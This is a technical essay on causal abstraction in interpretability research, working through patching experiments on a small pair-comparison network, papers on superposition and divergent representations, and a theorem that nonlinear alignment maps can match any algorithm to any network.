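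Among people with interviews, 75 per cent of those with coaching get the job, compared with 50 per cent of those without. This isn't an effect of coaching on the job. An interview is evidence of a pass, and for people with coaching, a pass is evidence of diligence. The Verma constraint is that a different average does not depend on coaching:

Σ_w P(Y=y | Z=z, W=w, X=x) × P(W=w | X=x) is the same for every x.

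With coaching, half the people pass. Among those with interviews, everyone who passed gets the job and nobody who failed does, so the average is 1 × ½ + 0 × ½, or 50 per cent. Without coaching, everyone fails, and half of those with interviews get the job, so the average is again 50 per cent.

Ibeling and Icard derive the constraint from their axioms. By composition and the exclusion restrictions, the probability of observing x, w, z and y together is

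P(X=x, W(X=x)=w, Z(W=w)=z, Y(Z=z)=y).

The only arc joins W and Y, so independence splits this into

P(X=x) × P(Z(W=w)=z) × P(W(X=x)=w, Y(Z=z)=y).

To get the conditional probability of y, we divide by P(X=x) × P(Z(W=w)=z) × P(W(X=x)=w). Multiplying by P(W=w | X=x), which equals P(W(X=x)=w), leaves only P(W(X=x)=w, Y(Z=z)=y). Summing over w gives P(Y(Z=z)=y), which doesn't contain x. The average is therefore the effect of setting Z, so we can estimate the effect of interviews without running an experiment. If the average depended on coaching in real data, the graph would be wrong.

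The usual method for reading independences from a graph would miss this constraint. It is called d-separation, and it looks at every path between two variables, whichever way the arrows point. A collider is a variable on the path with arrowheads pointing into it from both sides. A path is closed, given a set of variables that we hold constant statistically, in either of two cases:

- It contains a non-collider that is in the set.
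- It contains a collider such that neither it nor any of its descendants is in the set.

If every path is closed, the two variables are independent given the set. In the coaching graph, X and Z are independent given W, but no set separates X from Y. If we hold nothing constant, the path through W and Z is open. Holding W or Z constant closes that path but opens X → W ↔ Y, because W is a collider on the second path and Z is a descendant of W.

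We can also apply d-separation to potential outcomes by drawing one copy of the graph for each intervention. Ibeling and Icard show that every instance of their independence schema is an instance of this extended d-separation, so their theorem needs fewer axioms than one that assumes d-separation outright.

Ibeling and Icard left other patterns of arcs open in 2023, and nobody seems to have published a general answer since. A November 2026 version of Zhao's survey suggests that the answer depends on what an arc means. If an arc means only that outside factors may be correlated, the look-up construction appears to work for every graph without cycles. The outside factors are then the variables' lists of outcomes, and the independence schema makes these lists as independent as the missing arcs require.

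The schemas are not enough if every arc has to come from hidden common causes. Zhao proves that this reading allows fewer distributions for some graphs. Take four variables with arcs V₁ ↔ V₂ ↔ V₃ ↔ V₄ and no arrows. Let V₁ and V₄ be separate coin tosses, each recorded as 0 or 1, and let V₂ and V₃ be random bits that differ when both tosses are 1 and are equal otherwise. This distribution satisfies every independence in the schema. But if each arc stands for its own hidden cause, V₂ and V₃ can follow the rule at most 75 per cent of the time, which is a form of Bell's inequality from quantum physics. The conclusion that the schemas are not enough is an inference from Zhao's results, since Zhao doesn't discuss Ibeling and Icard's question.

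### Independences within a single world

The independence schema applies even to outcomes under interventions that nobody could carry out together. Suppose a drug (A) affects recovery (Y) partly by lowering blood pressure (M), and the graph has no arcs. The schema then implies that Y(A=1, M=m) is independent of M(A=0). To check this, we would need to know a patient's blood pressure without the drug and the same patient's recovery with it.

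Many statisticians dislike such cross-world assumptions because they can greatly affect an answer even when experiments can't test them. Suppose a quarter of patients would have low blood pressure both with and without a drug, a quarter in neither case, a quarter only with the drug, and a quarter only without it. Patients on the drug recover exactly when their blood pressure is what it would have been without the drug. If we give everyone the drug and also set their blood pressure, half recover, whichever level we choose. If we could instead give everyone the drug but stop it from changing their blood pressure, everyone would recover, but a calculation that assumes cross-world independence gives a recovery rate of 50 per cent.

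Shpitser, Richardson and Robins (2020), in *Multivariate Counterfactual Systems And Causal Graphical Models*, advocate a weaker model, the single-world model, which Robins introduced in 1986. It requires independence only among outcomes under the same intervention, so it rules out nothing in the drug example. Under this model, researchers can still estimate ordinary intervention effects from suitable data, but they cannot estimate effects such as the one with unchanged blood pressure from the variables in the graph alone. For three yes-or-no variables, each affecting all the later ones, independent outside factors imply 94 more constraints than the single-world model does, and for four variables they imply 32,423 more.

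Researchers can in principle test every independence in the weaker model. For a treatment that people normally choose, researchers would record what each person is about to choose, assign a treatment an instant later, and observe the outcome. Shpitser and colleagues acknowledge that this assumes it is possible to intervene at the last moment.

A single-world intervention graph, or SWIG, shows these independences. Suppose education (L) affects both enrolment and employment, and enrolment affects employment. To draw the SWIG for setting enrolment to 1, we split the enrolment node into the person's natural choice A, which keeps the incoming arrow from L, and the fixed value 1, which has the outgoing arrow to employment. We relabel employment as Y(A=1) because the intervention affects it, and leave L as it is. The only path between A and Y(A=1) now goes through L, so they are independent given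 L by d-separation. This is the usual assumption that education accounts for all confounding, read from a graph whose nodes are potential outcomes.

Ibeling and Icard prove that the exclusion restrictions and the independences from all the SWIGs fully characterise the single-world model for graphs without arcs. Zhao proves a similar theorem for graphs with arcs, and leaves out cross-world independences because no experiment could verify them.

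This objection has much less force for neural networks, because researchers can run the same input under incompatible interventions and so test even cross-world independences. They can also easily compute the quantity that causes trouble in medicine, the outcome if a patient took the drug but had the blood pressure they would have had without it. The equivalent for a network is its output on one input with an activation patched in from another. Geiger, Harding and Icard note that the study of direct and indirect effects already uses interchange interventions for this purpose.

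### The same circuit with different arrows

A graph describes a system only relative to a choice of variables. Geiger, Harding and Icard re-describe a circuit using D₁, which records whether the first two inputs match, and D₂, which computes the whole answer. Arrows run from the first two inputs to D₁, from all four inputs to D₂, and from D₂ to the output C. No arrow leaves D₁, so setting its value never changes the output.

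The original algorithm instead uses the variables B₁, which equals D₁, and B₂, which is 1 when D₁ = D₂. With these variables, the arrows run from the first two inputs to B₁, from the last two to B₂, and from both B₁ and B₂ to C. Setting B₁ can now change the output, even though B₁ and D₁ always have the same value. This is because changing B₁ while holding B₂ fixed also changes D₂, whereas setting D₁ leaves D₂ fixed. Whether the variable affects the output therefore depends on which description of the circuit we use.

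A new description can even introduce cycles. Suppose one neuron is h₁ = u, where u is the input, and a neuron in the next layer copies it, so h₂ = h₁. Let the new variables be the sum s = h₁ + h₂ and the difference d = h₁ − h₂. Since h₁ is half of s + d, the translated equations are

s = u + (s + d)/2 and d = u − (s + d)/2.

Each variable now depends on the other. The equations still have exactly one solution, s = 2u and d = 0, but the theorems about graphs no longer apply, since they assume no cycles. Rotating the activations within one layer of an ordinary feedforward network doesn't create cycles. Neurons in the same layer don't affect one another, so the new variables depend only on earlier layers.

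### Graphs of groups

Constructive abstraction puts low-level variables into groups, and a cluster graph does the same with the nodes of a graph. We draw an arrow from one group to another if any member of the first has an arrow to a member of the second, and we treat arcs the same way. The result must not contain a cycle. The definition of abstraction doesn't mention arrows, but Schooltink and Zennaro (2024) prove in *Aligning Graphical and Functional Causal Abstractions* that, under certain conditions, an abstraction that is correct for every intervention must have the cluster graph as its graph. Conversely, every cluster graph is the graph of some correct abstraction.

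The equivalence with constructive abstraction has several conditions:

- Neither model has cycles.
- Every low-level variable belongs to a group.
- Each group's values correspond one-to-one to the values of its high-level variable, so the abstraction merges no values.
- The two models agree on the distributions that result from interventions.
- Two variables are independent only if the graph implies it, an assumption called faithfulness.
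- Every combination of low-level values occurs for some setting of the outside factors.

Schooltink and Zennaro relax the second condition with partial cluster graphs. In their example, smoking and air pollution both cause tar deposits, which cause lung cancer and shortness of breath. If nobody can measure tar, we want to leave it out of the graph. Grouping it with smoking would make air pollution a cause of the smoking group, and grouping it with cancer would make the cancer group a cause of shortness of breath. A partial cluster graph omits tar and has arrows from both causes to both illnesses, plus an arc between the illnesses because tar was their common cause.

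Englberger and Dhami (2025), in *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, obtain a similar result for graphs without arcs. In their framework, the possible abstractions of a graph are the graphs we can reach by merging nodes and by deleting nodes that are not common causes, so we could not delete tar.

The condition on merging values matters most for networks, because an algorithm nearly always has fewer states than the activations it describes. Suppose Y = 2X + U, where all three are whole numbers, and the coarse model records only whether Y is odd. Changing X always changes Y by an even number, which doesn't affect whether Y is odd, so the coarse model has no arrow from X to Y. According to Schooltink and Zennaro, when values merge, an arrow in a correct abstraction still implies a corresponding arrow in the detailed model, but an arrow in the detailed model doesn't always imply one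 in the abstraction.

The small network that compares two pairs violates other conditions too. No input makes both h₁ and h₂ positive, so some combinations of values never occur. Faithfulness fails if the four inputs are independent coin tosses, because x₁ helps determine whether the first pair matches, yet the pair matches half the time whatever x₁ is. The algorithm is still a constructive abstraction of this network. The algorithm's arrows come from the equations the researcher wrote down, and the researcher can test them one input at a time with interchange interventions.

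## Whether interventions on a network presuppose independent features

Independence is the assumption that seems hardest to reconcile with trained networks. A critic of patching experiments could argue as follows:

1. The algorithm is a structural model, so it has a causal graph.
2. The graph implies that some variables are independent.
3. A network computes all its features from the same input, and those features tend to vary together.
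4. The algorithm therefore misdescribes the network, and patching can't show that the features have the causal roles it gives them.

It is true that algorithms have graphs and that features vary together. For example, features for funerals and sadness will often be active on the same prompts in ordinary text. Whether the conclusion follows depends on which independences the graph implies.

### Features with a common cause

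A graph implies independence only between variables that no arc joins, and this independence is between their potential outcomes, not their actual values. In the earlier algorithm for comparing two pairs, B₁ and B₂ record whether the first and second pairs match. If we treat the whole input as one variable, it has arrows to both B₁ and B₂, so the graph allows any amount of correlation between them. The independence schema applies only to the results of the two comparisons after we set the input. Setting the input fixes both results, and a constant is independent of everything. The same is true of any network without randomness, whatever prompts we run it on.

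The requirement is no longer trivial if we leave the input out of the graph and treat it as an outside factor. B₁ and B₂ then share that factor, so the graph needs an arc between them unless the inputs make them independent. A researcher who omits a needed arc makes a false claim. Drawing the arc doesn't affect whether a model counts as a constructive abstraction, because the definition doesn't mention arcs.

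In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) use "structural causal model" in its narrower sense, which requires independent outside factors. A network whose input is a single variable still qualifies because it has only one outside factor.

### Two comparisons that always agree

We can test the critic's argument on an extreme case. Suppose we run the small network for this task only on inputs where x₁ = x₂ exactly when x₃ = x₄. Eight of the 16 inputs qualify, four in which both pairs match and four in which neither does. B₁ and B₂ are then always equal, and the network always answers yes. If the eight inputs are equally likely, no two of the four numbers are correlated, but the two comparisons are perfectly correlated.

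We can learn very little about how the network works from recording it on these inputs. The output never changes, so it isn't associated with anything. The sum h₁ + h₂ always equals h₃ + h₄, so we can't tell whether the answer depends on one group of hidden units, on both, or on neither. An algorithm that outputs yes without using the input would fit the recordings just as well.

Patching distinguishes these possibilities. We take (1, 1, 0, 0) as the base and (1, 0, 1, 0) as the source:

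| Run | h₁, h₂ | h₃, h₄ | y | Network's answer | B₁, B₂ | Algorithm's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | Yes | 1, 1 | Yes |
| Source | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 | Yes | 0, 0 | Yes |
| Base, with h₁ and h₂ patched | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.01 | No | 0, 1 | No |
| Base, with all four patched | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 | Yes | 0, 0 | Yes |

Patching one group changes the answer, and patching both changes it back. The network's answer therefore depends on whether the groups agree, even though they always agree on these inputs. All 64 combinations of base and source give the answer that the algorithm predicts. They must, because the algorithm abstracts the network on all 16 inputs, and abstraction is defined by comparing the two models one input at a time. The abstraction still holds if some inputs are removed or made more common than others.

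An abstraction claim about individual inputs depends on the algorithm's missing arrows, but not on independence between its variables. The algorithm has no arrow directly from an input to the answer, because the inputs affect the answer only through B₁ and B₂. In the earlier variant, the second layer uses h₁ when x₁ is 1 and h₂ when x₁ is 0, so x₁ has an extra route to the answer. This variant also outputs yes on all eight correlated inputs. But if we swap h₁ and h₂ between runs, 16 of the 64 swaps give an answer that the algorithm doesn't predict.

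### Working from recordings

Independence matters again if nobody intervenes. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues use Judea Pearl's causal ladder to classify claims about networks. The lowest rung covers associations, such as whether certain activations predict that a model will refuse a request. The middle rung covers interventions, such as whether changing those activations changes how often the model refuses. The top rung covers counterfactuals, such as whether a change would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that it answered. Evidence from a lower rung does not justify claims on a higher one.

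A probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property from recorded activations, provides evidence only about associations. On the eight correlated inputs, a probe on h₁ and h₂ could perfectly predict whether the second pair matches, although neither unit receives x₃ or x₄. Joshi and colleagues describe the same problem for refusal. Activations may predict refusal only because an earlier layer encodes some other concept that influences both the activations and refusal.

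Xia and Bareinboim (2024), in *Neural Causal Abstractions*, study abstraction where researchers can't avoid this problem. They assume that the detailed model is hidden and that researchers have only limited data, such as observations. In one of their examples, a cancer drug comes in two doses. Half of the patients are wealthy, and they are much more likely to take both doses. If patients take both, 90 per cent of the wealthy and 10 per cent of the others recover. Among patients who miss a dose, 10 per cent recover.

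Suppose a coarse model records only whether patients completed a two-dose treatment and whether they recovered. About 85 per cent of those who completed it recovered, mainly because 94 per cent of them were wealthy. If somebody gave everyone both doses, only 50 per cent would recover. A coarse model with an arrow from treatment to recovery, but no arc between them to represent confounding, can reproduce the recorded data exactly, but it wrongly predicts that 85 per cent would recover under this intervention.

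Xia and Bareinboim prove that a coarse model that matches the detailed model's observational data will almost never match the effects of interventions unless further assumptions constrain it. They get those assumptions from a cluster graph, which requires researchers to know only how groups of variables are connected. In the drug example, if we know that wealth is the only common cause of treatment and recovery, we can average the recovery rates of wealthy and other patients who took both doses, 90 and 10 per cent, to get the correct rate of 50 per cent. This calculation fails if the graph omits another common cause.

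Xia and Bareinboim say that constructing a coarse model is "somewhat immediate" when the detailed one is known. We group the variables, merge their values, and apply the translation to the original functions. The grouping must not create cycles, and merged values must have the same downstream effects. The second requirement, which they call the abstract invariance condition, is essentially what makes merging doses of aspirin safe. In the drug example, this procedure gives a coarse model in which treatment and recovery share an outside factor, and the model correctly predicts 50 per cent.

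A trained network is a known model, since researchers have all its weights and can run any intervention on it. They need a causal graph's independence assumptions only if they try to infer the effects of interventions from recorded activations.

### Counterfactuals about a single run

Joshi and colleagues are also cautious about the top rung of the ladder. They imagine a language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". What would it have output if the activations in layer 5 had been the ones it has for "The Colosseum is in"? Pearl's procedure for such questions has three steps:

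1. Use what happened to infer the outside factors.
2. Carry out the intervention.
3. Recompute the outcome with the outside factors held fixed.

Some researchers argue that activation patching performs only the intervention step of computing a counterfactual, because it lacks the structural model needed for the other two steps, abduction and prediction. They conclude that most counterfactual claims in interpretability are really claims about interventions.

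This seems too cautious for questions about activations. The outside factor is the prompt, which the researcher already knows, so it doesn't have to be inferred. The structural model is the network itself, and running it from the patched layer onwards recomputes the outcome with the prompt held fixed. If the network samples words at random, the software can reuse the same random numbers. The researcher can therefore answer the question about the Eiffel Tower directly from the patched run.

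The caution is more useful for averages, because a 50 per cent refusal rate stays the same even if a patch reverses every response. Readers who see only the rate can't tell what would have happened on a particular prompt, but the researchers have the individual results and can report them.

A counterfactual about a concept, such as "if the model had represented the landmark as being in Rome", doesn't describe an intervention until somebody specifies which activations represent the landmark's location. Replacing all of layer 5 changes the represented location and probably much else. An alignment map specifies which activations correspond to the concept, but we can compute every activation-level counterfactual without knowing which map to use.

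Claims about "the" mechanism also imply that it is unique. As Joshi and colleagues point out, a patch that changes the output shows that the patched component is sufficient to change it, but other components may be too. Researchers can silence the component on a given prompt to check whether that prompt's output depends on it. To show that the mechanism is unique, they would also have to rule out the alternatives.

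To test how often interpretability papers overstate their evidence, Joshi and colleagues had a language model compare the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the methods behind them. Seven models repeated the classification. In the main analysis, 53.5 per cent of the claims allowed a stronger reading than the method supported. The figure fell to 47.0 per cent after they excluded cases that rested only on conventional phrases such as "the circuit". Their top category is broader than Pearl's counterfactual rung because it includes claims of uniqueness and verbs such as "encodes", so the figures don't measure how often researchers need a counterfactual that they can't compute.

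### Telling correlated features apart

Patching on the eight correlated inputs shows that the network has two separate variables, but not which comparison each one represents. Suppose we match them the wrong way round, with B₁ as h₃ and h₄, and B₂ as h₁ and h₂. All 64 swaps of a single group still agree with the algorithm, because the two comparisons have the same result on all eight inputs. On all 16 inputs, the wrong matching agrees in only 128 of 256 cases, no better than chance.

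In a network this small, we could also check the connections, since h₁ and h₂ receive only x₁ and x₂. In a language model, most features depend on large parts of the prompt, so researchers usually need prompts on which the two candidate variables differ. If the variables agree on every prompt tested, even perfect interchange intervention accuracy can't justify the labels.

The problem is worse for researchers who look for features without first proposing an algorithm. Causal representation learning studies when data are enough to recover the hidden variables that produced them, apart from the variables' order and scale. Researchers in this field generally assume that the variables are interpretable and generate the data through an unknown function. Recovering them usually takes data from several different interventions on the variables.

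Joshi and colleagues illustrate why some such condition is necessary with an autoencoder, a network that converts data into hidden coordinates and then reconstructs the data from them. If we mix the coordinates in any reversible way and undo the mixing before the reconstruction, the result is exactly as accurate. One solution might have separate coordinates for speech and music while another blends the two in every coordinate, and we can't choose between them by how accurately they reconstruct the data.

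Sparse shift autoencoders avoid this ambiguity by learning from pairs of texts that differ in a few unknown concepts. If the differences are varied enough, the method provably recovers the concepts that change, again apart from order and scale. But if sentiment and topic always change together, the method can't recover them separately. The two comparisons that always agree raise the same problem, except that here we have no algorithm from which to work out that there should be two variables.

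These cases require that each variable sometimes changes without the other. This is weaker than statistical independence, because sentiment and topic can be strongly correlated overall as long as some pairs of texts differ in only one of them. Even when a feature is successfully recovered, it remains open whether the model uses it. As Joshi and colleagues note, a guarantee that the feature is unique doesn't show this, and showing it requires an intervention.

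### Averages on other inputs

Average effects also depend on how features vary together. Suppose we set h₁ and h₂ to 0 in the original network, so that it treats the first pair as matching whatever the input. We can measure how often it answers yes on three sets of equally likely inputs:

| Inputs | Yes before | Yes after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pairs match or neither does | 100% | 50% | −50 points |
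| All 16 inputs | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Exactly one pair matches | 0% | 50% | +50 points |

The same intervention on the same network lowers the rate, leaves it unchanged or raises it, depending on how often the two comparisons agree. The algorithm correctly predicts all three results, but only if we know that frequency. A researcher who measured the average on one set of inputs and expected it to hold on another would be wrong, even with a perfect account of each individual input.

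Joshi and colleagues connect this with transportability, the study of when causal effects from one setting apply in another. They cite edits to a model's knowledge that fail when somebody rephrases the prompt, and steering vectors (directions added to activations to change a model's behaviour) that can work less well on new kinds of prompts.

Averages are harder still to transfer if a high-level value merges activations with different effects. Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, allow such merges and treat the lost detail as a new outside factor. An intervention on the high-level variable then becomes a random choice among the detailed interventions it could correspond to. They call the resulting high-level model a projected abstraction.

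In Xia and Bareinboim's example, two companies sell three insurance plans. On plans 1 and 3, 90 per cent of claims succeed, compared with 10 per cent on plan 2. A data scientist merges plans 1 and 2 into a category called "cheap". Plan 1 makes up 80 per cent of the first company's cheap plans and 20 per cent of the second's. Claims on cheap plans therefore succeed 74 per cent of the time with the first company and 26 per cent with the second.

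In the detailed model, the company makes no difference to the outcome once we know the plan. In the coarse model, we know only that the plan is cheap, so the company still makes a difference, and merging the plans has added an arrow from the company to the outcome. Merging activations could have the same result. If several patterns of activation count as "October" and some work better than others, the kind of prompt they come from would affect the patched answer, although the algorithm has no arrow from the kind of prompt to the answer. Averaging over one collection of prompts would hide this effect, and the average would change with the collection.

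### Features at right angles

"Independent" has another meaning in this literature. The principle of independent causal mechanisms holds that changing one mechanism does not influence the others or give information about them. This is closer to autonomy than to a lack of correlation, because it concerns the effects of changing part of the system. Miller and colleagues apply the principle to features in language models, where they want an intervention on one feature to leave the others unchanged.

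A sparse autoencoder rewrites each list of activations as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. The dictionary has more directions than the activation space has dimensions, so they can't all be at right angles to each other, and changing one feature also changes the measured value of any feature it overlaps with. For example, if two features have the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), both of length one, adding 5 units of the first raises the measured value of the second by 3. If the second direction were (0, 1), its measured value would not change.

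This kind of overlap is different from correlation. In the pairs network, the two groups of hidden units are at right angles, and we can change either without changing the other, even when the inputs make them always agree. Two features could also overlap and still be statistically independent.

Miller and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error that overlap causes in the output, assuming that the model combines and reads its features linearly. The part of the bound that concerns the intervention is proportional to

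δ²(d − 1)μ,

where δ is the size of the change, d is the number of features, and μ is the average squared overlap between two different directions. This part makes no assumption about how the features vary together. The rest of the bound covers errors that exist before anyone intervenes. Miller and colleagues assume independent feature strengths, among other things, only to simplify that part.

For their main experiment, they inserted an autoencoder with 65,536 features after layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, Google's 26-layer language model. They first trained the autoencoder with a penalty on overlap between the features' directions. Then they fixed the directions and trained the language model on mathematics problems, with all the information at that layer forced to pass through the features. They compared three penalty strengths with no penalty.

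To test interventions, they found 12 features for male first names and chose 30 word problems about men. Whenever the feature for the name in the problem became active, they turned it off and inserted the feature for another name. Trying every ordered pair of names on every problem gave 3,960 examples. With the strongest penalty, the new name appeared in 74.9 per cent of the answers, compared with 62.2 per cent without a penalty. Accuracy on the problems did not differ significantly.

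Miller and colleagues found weaker support in two further measures, which were how much of the original wording stayed the same after the intervention and how much the set of active features changed. The strongest penalty did slightly better than no penalty on both measures, preserving 77.3 per cent of the wording compared with 76.3 per cent. The two weaker penalties did worse than none on both. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that a man's name has no bearing on the arithmetic, so the unchanged accuracy is only a mild test of whether the intervention affected anything else.

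The experiment shows that features with less overlap can make interventions cleaner in a model retrained for that purpose, but not that patching an ordinary model requires such features. If features overlap, a researcher can still replace a subspace that contains all of them, or include the side effects in the causal model. Overlap does make it harder to claim that an intervention changed only one concept.

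### States the network never produces

Miller and colleagues inserted each name at a strength of 200, which they chose after trying values between 10 and 500. An intervention like this may push activations outside their normal range. Ordinary patching takes each value from a real run but can still combine values that never occur together. For instance, our patch set the hidden units to (1, 0, 0, 0), which never occurs on the eight correlated inputs.

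Grant, Han and colleagues, in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, study how common such states are and whether they matter. They start with a class of inputs whose activations fill a disc of radius r. Suppose one run is at the right edge of the disc, at (r, 0) from the centre, and another is at the top, at (0, r). Patching the first coordinate of the first run into the second gives (r, r), which is outside the disc, about 1.41r from the centre. They show that enough patches will produce a point outside any shape except a box whose sides line up with the patched coordinates.

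Patching produces only natural states exactly when those states form a box, meaning that every value of one coordinate can occur with every value of the others. This condition is again weaker than statistical independence. If the two comparisons agreed on 99 per cent of inputs, they would be strongly correlated, but every combination of results could still occur. The network might handle the rare combinations badly, but they would still be states that it sometimes reaches.

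Grant and colleagues then examined three common methods: adding the average difference between two groups of activations, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them, and using a later version of distributed alignment search. They measured the earth mover's distance between the altered and natural activations, which is the least total movement needed to turn one set of points into the other. For all three methods, this distance was larger than the distance between samples of natural activations. They stress that this alone doesn't invalidate the methods.

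Some unnatural states are harmless. Suppose later layers use only the sign of a feature, and the feature is usually 1 in short prompts and 3 in long ones. Patching a 1 into a long prompt creates an unnatural combination, but the sign is the same, so the output doesn't change. Similarly, a change along a direction that the next layer's weights cancel out can't affect anything later.

Other unnatural states activate what Grant and colleagues call hidden pathways, parts of the network that are inactive on natural inputs but influence the output after an intervention. In their example, a network classifies an input as A if at least one of three units is active. Natural members of A activate either the first unit or the second, members of B activate none, and no natural input activates the third. When the researcher adds the average difference between A and B to two members of B, the network reclassifies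 both as A. One is reclassified because the first unit becomes active, as it does for some natural members of A. The other is reclassified only because the third unit becomes active, so the intervention gives the expected result through a hidden pathway rather than one the network uses for natural members of A.

Our correlated example also has a hidden pathway. In the pairs network, the second-layer unit k₁ is positive only when the first pair differs and the second pair matches, which never happens on the eight correlated inputs. After the patch, k₁ is 1, and without k₁ the answer would have stayed yes. So the patch correctly shows how the network would respond if the comparisons disagreed, but it doesn't show that the network uses k₁ to answer any of the eight inputs. On the full set of 16 inputs, k₁ is active on four, so the pathway is no longer hidden. Whether a pathway is hidden therefore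 depends on which inputs we take as natural, and a researcher should state those inputs as part of the claim.

The case would be harder if the network had trained only on the eight correlated inputs. Every correct answer would be yes, so training would not push the network to respond sensibly to states in which the comparisons disagree. The patched answer would still be a fact about that network, but it might reflect an accident of training rather than something the network had learned to do.

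An unnatural state can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extend their example with a third class, C, and a separate number that represents the context. After the patch, the network still answers A when this number is below 0.75, but it answers C above that. Without the patch, it answers C only above 1.25. The patch would look safe to a researcher who tested it only in contexts below 0.75. Testing every context is impossible in a large model, so Grant and colleagues recommend that researchers report how far their interventions move activations from natural ones and test the interventions in varied contexts.

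They also tried to reduce the problem by adding a penalty when distributed alignment search learns its directions. The penalty is based on the distance between each patched state and the average of natural states with the same high-level values. On a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty brought patched states closer to natural ones without lowering interchange intervention accuracy.

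Grant and colleagues tested a version of the new method that uses only the distance between patched and natural states, not the network's answers, on a small artificial task with ten classes. Accuracy was above 99 per cent with or without the method, but the method reduced the distance from 0.032 to 0.007. The directions it found also transferred better to classes not used in the search. Across 30 searches, directions with smaller distances tended to transfer better, and distance accounted for 73 per cent of the variation in transfer. Grant and colleagues caution that staying closer to natural states makes hidden pathways less likely but doesn't rule them out.

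The penalty needs natural states with the right combination of values, and none exist when the features are perfectly correlated. On the eight inputs, no run has a first pair that differs and a second pair that matches, so there is no average to use as a target. A researcher could look for other inputs that separate the features, as the full set of 16 does. If none exist, the patched run still shows what the network would do in that state, though the network never reaches it on its own.

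## Whether any network can be matched to any algorithm

Geiger, Harding and Icard define what it takes for a system to implement an algorithm, but they leave open which re-descriptions of the system to permit. Distributed alignment search permits only rotations of a layer's activations. If we permit every reversible re-description, nearly every network implements nearly every algorithm. Philosophers met a similar problem decades earlier, when they asked what it takes for a physical object to carry out a computation.

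### Rocks and automata

In an early account from 1967, Hilary Putnam proposed that an object carries out a computation if we can map its physical states to the computation's states so that the two change in step. Putnam himself attacked accounts of this kind in 1988, as did John Searle in 1992. Their arguments are called triviality arguments because they conclude that such a mapping is far too easy to find.

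Suppose a program goes through the states A, B, A, B, and a rock in the sun warms from 20 to 21, 22 and 23 degrees. If we map 20 and 22 degrees to A, and 21 and 23 degrees to B, the rock goes through the program's states in the right order. We could match the rock to any other four-step run in the same way, because it never repeats a temperature and we can label each temperature as we like.

David Chalmers replied in a 1996 paper that asks whether a rock implements every finite-state automaton. He objected that the labels describe only the sequence that happened, not what the rock would have done if it had started in a different state. He also objected to treating the state of a computation as a single item. In his account, a state has several components, each component corresponds to its own part of the object, and the parts must affect one another as the components do.

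Causal abstraction seems to meet these demands. Each of the algorithm's variables has its own group of low-level variables, and the two models must match in what would happen under interventions as well as in what did happen. One might therefore expect any triviality argument against it to fail.

### The theorem and its assumptions

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved otherwise. Their theorem concerns alignment maps that apply a separate reversible function to each layer, turning its activations into the same number of new coordinates. The researcher divides these coordinates among the algorithm's variables, leaving some unused. Patching then works as in distributed alignment search, with this function in place of the rotation. The map can't change the network's input or reinterpret its output, and patched values must come from actual runs,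 which may themselves have been patched.

Within these limits, some map makes any algorithm match any network perfectly, provided that five assumptions hold:

- We could list all the possible inputs one after another, even if the list never ends. This is true of texts and of digital images.
- No layer loses information about the input, so two different inputs never produce the same activations.
- Starting from any layer, some setting of the activations makes each possible output the clear winner.
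- The network has room for the algorithm. Each of the algorithm's variables gets a neuron, in an order compatible with the algorithm's own, and every layer has at least one neuron left over.
- The network solves the task.

The second assumption excludes some networks, including the small one for comparing two pairs. Its units h₁ and h₂ are both 0 whether the first pair is (0, 0) or (1, 1), so no re-description of that layer can recover which pair it was. Larger networks usually preserve more information about their inputs. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer (the design behind most language models) with random weights gives different inputs different activations with probability one, if we treat its weights and activations as exact real numbers. They also checked a small trained network on 1,280,000 random inputs, and no two had the same activations.

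The third assumption can fail in language models, where some words may never be able to receive the highest probability. Sutter and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting this is rare in practice. The fifth assumption is unavoidable, since an algorithm that always gives the right answer can't match a network that sometimes gives the wrong one.

### Writing the answers into the map

We can illustrate the proof with a network that solves the pairs task on all 16 possible inputs and, unlike ours, has different activations for each. We number the inputs from 1 to 16 and re-describe a hidden layer of two neurons so that both new coordinates equal the input's number. The activations for input 5, for example, become (5, 5).

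We then assign the first coordinate to B₁, the variable that records whether the first pair matches, and leave the second coordinate unused. We find the value of B₁ from the number 5 by looking up whether the first pair matches in input 5.

Now we patch B₁ from a run on input 9 into a run on input 5. The coordinates become (9, 5). In ordinary runs the two numbers are equal, so we are still free to decide which activations (9, 5) stands for. We work out the algorithm's answer when B₁ comes from input 9 and everything else comes from input 5, and choose activations from which the network gives that answer. We do the same for each of the 240 pairs of different inputs, and the match is perfect.

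The third assumption guarantees that suitable activations exist. A small enough change to them doesn't alter the answer, so there are infinitely many to choose from. Every pair can therefore have its own activations, which keeps the map reversible.

The full proof goes through the network layer by layer. A language model has infinitely many possible inputs, but they can be put in a list, and so can all the patches we could make between them. No list can contain every real number, so there are always unused activation values. A computer stores each activation with a limited number of digits, so the theorem strictly applies only to an idealised network.

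We used the algorithm to build the map in this construction, so when a patch later produces the predicted answer, it is because we wrote that answer into the map. The network only has to represent different inputs differently, be able to produce each answer, and answer correctly when nobody intervenes.

### Why more causal structure does not help

The match succeeds even though the theorem respects the requirements of structural causal models. The algorithm and the network are both structural models without feedback, so they obey composition and reversibility. The map never mixes layers, so it respects the order of computation. Because the map is invertible, interventions on the new coordinates combine just as ordinary interventions do.

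The construction passes the same-value swaps that test composition, because we chose the activations for (9, 5) and every other pair to agree with the algorithm. It is also consistent with the missing arrows. In the algorithm, the first two values of an input affect the answer only through B₁, so once B₁ is taken from input 9, the first two values of input 5 affect neither the predicted answer nor the network's. The match doesn't depend on whether the variables are independent, because it holds for each input separately.

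*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that exact agreement under interventions doesn't show where the network represents each high-level variable. Constructive abstraction is meant to supply the location by giving each variable its own block. In the example, B₁'s block is the first coordinate, which depends on both neurons in a way we made up, so identifying that block gives us no information about which part of the network does what.

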